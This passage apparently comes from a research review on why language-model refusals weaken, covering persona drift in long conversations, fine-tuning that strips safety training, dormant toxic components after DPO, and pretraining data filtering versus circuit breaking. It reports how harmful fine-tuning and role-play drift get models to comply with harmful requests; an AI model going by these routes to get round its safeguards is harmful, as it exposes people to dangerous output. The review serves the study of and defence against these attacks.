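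The drift also did not build up as fatigue would. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, though the conversation so far had shaped each message.

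Lu and colleagues tested whether drift affects refusals by having Qwen 3 32B play one of many roles in the first turn and then asking it a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant. Preventing the model's activity from moving too far from the Assistant cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

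Some models also drift when the subject is not emotional. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. It began almost immediately in some models and after dozens of steps in others, while one model hardly changed. Shortening a session by replacing its older part with a summary did not reliably reverse the drift, which suggests that length alone did not cause it.

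### A control for length

Most of these experiments changed the length and content of a conversation together, which can mislead researchers. *PsychoPass* (2026) trained classifiers on measurements from 7,525 adversarial conversations and found that the classifiers relied mostly on the number of turns. When the researchers removed that number, the classifiers relied on another measurement that grows with length instead.

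The remedy is to compare each conversation with neutral text of equal length. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) did this for factual questions. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer, then told the model to start afresh and answer correctly. The pressure left a lasting effect of 0.303 on the paper's scale, while a neutral conversation with the same number of turns left one of −0.007. In *AMEL* (2026), which tested how earlier judgements influence later ones, neutral filler had a much smaller effect than a history of judgements, but it still had some effect in a Llama model. Length alone may therefore have a small effect in some models, so researchers should measure it.

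In such a test of refusals, every conversation would have the same number of turns and tokens and end with the same harmful request. The earlier part would vary, containing either neutral text, harmless requests that the model answers, harmful requests that it refuses, or harmful requests that it answers. The neutral text would need to be coherent and unrelated to the final request. To isolate the effect of earlier compliance, researchers could keep the user's messages and replace only the model's replies with neutral text of equal length. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses this method for other tasks.

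Each conversation would also need a version that ends with a similar but harmless request. If a long neutral text made a model refuse both requests more often, or fail at both, the cause would be a general loss of ability. The result would be evidence about the control of refusals only if the change were limited to the harmful request.

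## Undoing refusal training, and leaving the knowledge out

Unlike a long conversation, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can weaken refusals in every later conversation. If refusal training only suppresses a pretrained response, a little fine-tuning should bring it back. If the model never learned the response, fine-tuning would have to teach it from scratch.

### Extinction and relearning

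A rat that hears a tone before each electric shock soon freezes whenever it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call *extinction*.

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, treats extinction as unlearning. On each trial, the strength of the association, V, moves part of the way towards the outcome:

change in V = rate × (outcome − V)

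The outcome is 1 with a shock and 0 without one. With a learning rate of 0.3, V reaches 0.97 after ten shocks and falls to 0.03 after ten tones without shocks. The rat would then be almost where it started, so relearning would take about as long as the original learning.

Real animals relearn faster than that, and the old response can return without any relearning. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes the first three effects in the table. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for a language model that has learned to refuse.

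| Effect | What happens after extinction | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes | None, because weights don't change by themselves |
| Renewal | The animal returns to the place where it learned the response | A request in a context unlike those in safety training |
| Reinstatement | The animal gets a shock without the tone | Fine-tuning on helpful answers to harmless requests (a loose match) |
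| Rapid reacquisition | The tone and the shock occur together again | Fine-tuning on compliant answers to harmful requests |

Renewal occurs in people, rodents and pigeons, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*. The response can also return in a place where the animal has neither learned nor extinguished it. Extinction therefore seems to depend more on its setting than the original learning does.

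*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), a review, concludes that extinction depends mostly on new inhibitory learning rather than on erasing the original learning. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton compares a tone that has undergone extinction to an ambiguous word, because context determines which of its two meanings applies. Bouton extends this account to counterconditioning, in which the old cue comes to predict something else. Refusal training is closer to counterconditioning than to plain extinction, because it rewards a different response to the same request.

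Fast relearning shows that some of the old learning remains, but it doesn't alone prove that anything suppressed the old response, because people also relearn faster after ordinary forgetting. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this as *savings*, the share of the original effort saved when relearning. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated his experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours memorising nonsense syllables. After a day, relearning took 21.3 repetitions on average, compared with 31.2 for the first learning, a saving of 32%. After 31 days, it took 28.2 compared with 29.4, a saving of 4%.

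### Refusals lost to ordinary fine-tuning

The early evidence on language models came from researchers who did what a company's customer might do. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score.

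| Model and fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Openly harmful examples did far more damage. A hundred of them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 91.8%, although its developers had presumably used vastly more examples to make it safe. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data helped only partly, leaving the rate at about 20 to 22%.

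Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. The model may forget how to refuse, or training it to be more helpful may work against refusing. Neither explanation requires fine-tuning to release a suppressed response.

Harmless data doesn't always have this effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic. Its attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose only from 7% to 8%, and it fell slightly on two other sets. The type of data may explain the difference from the earlier results. A topic label is barely an answer, while Alpaca and Dolly train a model on thousands of examples of doing what a user asks. The training method also differed, because Wang and colleagues added a small set of weights and trained only those.

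In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 16 models on specially prepared harmless data, using 1,000 samples for each of the 13 open models. Safety scores fell by about 50 percentage points on average.

### Holding on to fifty tokens

Wang and colleagues also developed PACT, a defence for when the fine-tuning data contains harmful examples. It builds on the finding that safety training mostly changes a few words near the start of an answer.

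The PACT paper compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model, token by token, on safe answers to harmful requests. It picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for these tokens move away from those of the original assistant, but it doesn't penalize changes to other tokens.

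In the main test, 500 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. The original model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 7%.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, PACT (%) | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Attack success, PACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.7 | 80.9 | 94.5 | 29.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.9 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 20.5 |
| Topics of news articles | 89.9 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 13.5 |

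The penalty preserved most refusals and reduced accuracy only slightly. But the choice of tokens explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 73%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69%, and giving the more important tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came when Wang and colleagues changed the reference probabilities by mixing in those the original assistant gives when it receives the answer so far without the harmful request. The final version, which adds one more adjustment, had a rate of 13.5%.

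In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, blocking the 50 tokens altogether raised attack success only from 33.5% to 41.5%, so the model had other ways of giving a safe answer.

PACT is relevant to the comparison with inhibition because it helps preserve the scores of tokens that belong to refusals but does not directly suppress harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data quickly lowered the refusal tokens' scores in the first four positions of an answer, and PACT slowed the decline. Fine-tuning therefore seems more likely to have weakened the models' support for refusing than their suppression of compliance.

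### Toxic components that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated whether training removes a harmful response or leaves it dormant. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they compared the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, before and after training it with DPO to write less obscene and insulting text.

They worked with the model's MLP layers. Each of these layers contains thousands of units, and its output is a weighted sum:

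output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each unit adds a pattern v, stored in the model's weights, with a strength m that depends on the input. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxic text from the model's activity, then picked the 128 units whose patterns best matched the classifier. Many of these patterns made swear words and insults more probable.

DPO reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic patterns. Small changes across many earlier units shifted the activity reaching the toxic units so that it activated them less. When the researchers made seven of the toxic units more sensitive to their input, the score rose to 0.458.

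Suppressing the toxic units explains only a small part of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they set the toxic units to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The highest figure came from GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied.

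The rest came from small changes across all the units. Units that promoted toxic text became less active, and units that countered it became more active. When Yang and colleagues adjusted every unit whose change had lowered toxicity, they reproduced 85 to 121% of DPO's effect. The result could exceed 100% because they left out the 42 to 48% of units whose changes had raised toxicity.

So preference training both dampened one response and strengthened the alternatives, as in competition between responses. However, these models learned to continue a text politely rather than to refuse a request. A refusal has to replace a whole answer, whereas avoiding a swear word may take only a different next word.

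### A pull towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why safety training should be easy to undo. They treat a language model as a text compressor. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training a model to predict its data better is therefore the same as training it to encode that data in fewer bits.

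Suppose a model has to compress a huge set of pretraining text, a much smaller set of alignment examples, and an even smaller set of new examples. If the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set, then according to a theorem by Ji and colleagues, adding new examples worsens compression of the alignment set roughly k times as fast as it worsens compression of the pretraining text. With k at 10,000, a change that hardly affected how well the model compressed ordinary text could wipe out its alignment. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

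The theorem describes a model that compresses all three sets together, but real training uses them one after another, and the latest examples can have a disproportionate influence for their number. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. The theorem makes it plausible that safety training is fragile but doesn't establish how fragile it is.

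Their experiments tested two consequences. The first, *resistance*, is that moving a model back towards pretraining should be easier than moving it further away. They saved three versions of a model during one round of fine-tuning, then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower error for all three models and all three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The earlier versions' answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the error even if the models had no tendency to return towards pretraining.

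The second consequence is *rebound*. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training were the safest before the unsafe training, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe than the others. In every model the decline slowed after the initial drop, and the researchers interpret this as the model settling near its pretrained behaviour.

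A simpler explanation for the speed is that training pushes hardest on improbable answers, and a very safe model gives unsafe answers the lowest probability. This explains the fast start but not why the safest models ended up worse, so rebound may be real.

Rebound also grew with pretraining. TinyLlama models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens lost their safe behaviour faster at first than models of the same size pretrained on 2 trillion. Scores also fell faster in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. A better-practised habit should return more easily, so this supports the comparison with human habits. But Ji and colleagues measured only how safe the answers were (or how positive, in a parallel test with film reviews). Unsafe fine-tuning teaches a model to be unsafe, so a low safety score doesn't show that the model had returned to its pretrained answers.

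### Models that never learned

A better test of whether knowledge has survived is to compare a model that learned something and then had it suppressed with one that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built both kinds in *Deep Ignorance*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. For safety, they measured *proxy* knowledge, meaning facts from nearby areas of biology that are not dangerous in themselves.

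The filter started with a list of technical terms, and about 8 to 9% of documents contained at least two of them. The strictest version removed all of these documents. A milder version passed some of them to a classifier, which kept those that covered only general biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training.

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On the standard test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. They found no loss of ability in other subjects, common sense or reading.

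For comparison, the researchers gave models trained on unfiltered data a strong post-training defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Data filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well until they retrained the models.

Fine-tuning on relevant scientific text is the equivalent of relearning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. That is still little compared with pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the cost of collecting suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology, so missing background knowledge may be part of the reason the models relearned slowly.

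Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave a clearer result. It quickly undid circuit breaking, and the model could again answer questions about the filtered topics. The filtered models learned nothing about those topics from the same text, so the text can't have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, which must have survived in its weights. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to an extinguished response that returns without relearning.

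But filtering removes only facts, so when a prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering covered more cases than either did alone. None of the defences held when the researchers both supplied the answer and fine-tuned the model.

Filtering also seems to work badly against behavioral tendencies. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning either. They suspect that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, but that a tendency such as trying to comply with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. A model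 can learn to answer questions from almost any text that contains questions and answers.

### Released or reselected

The prediction that a suppressed response returns easily is well supported for knowledge, at least with circuit breaking. Refusals can also disappear after little training, but this is weaker evidence of suppression because the selection view predicts it too.

Suppose post-training has made a careful assistant character 1,000 times as probable as one that helps with anything, and each new example of compliance with a harmful request is three times as probable coming from the second character as from the first. After seven examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 2,200, and the character that helps with anything is now the more probable one. Fine-tuning doesn't update probabilities this neatly, but the calculation shows that a few examples can bring back a character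 as easily as they can lift a suppression.

A third possibility is that compliance never went away. A rat whose fear has been extinguished stops freezing at the tone, but an assistant that refuses harmful requests still complies with nearly everything else. Fine-tuning only has to extend that compliance to a few more cases. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly may do this, and a model that first learned to comply in post-training could lose its refusals in the same way.

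The evidence about what returns is mixed. The toxic units in GPT-2 medium and the knowledge that came back after training on Wikipedia look like released responses. Refusals are less uniform. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened them most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and on every dataset. A penalty-based view of training can explain this if the margin in favour of refusing was smallest in those categories. The selection view can also explain it, because an obliging character might help with a campaign but still refuse something crueller. Real novels restored far more text from memorised books than generated stories did, which favours the selection view.

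Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by recording a base model's answers to harmful requests before safety training and collecting equally harmful answers from an unrelated model. They would then safety-train the base model and fine-tune it on harmless text. If the fine-tuning lifts suppression, the model's original answers should gain the most probability. If it selects a new character, both sets of answers should become more probable, and the model's behavior in unrelated conversations should change too.
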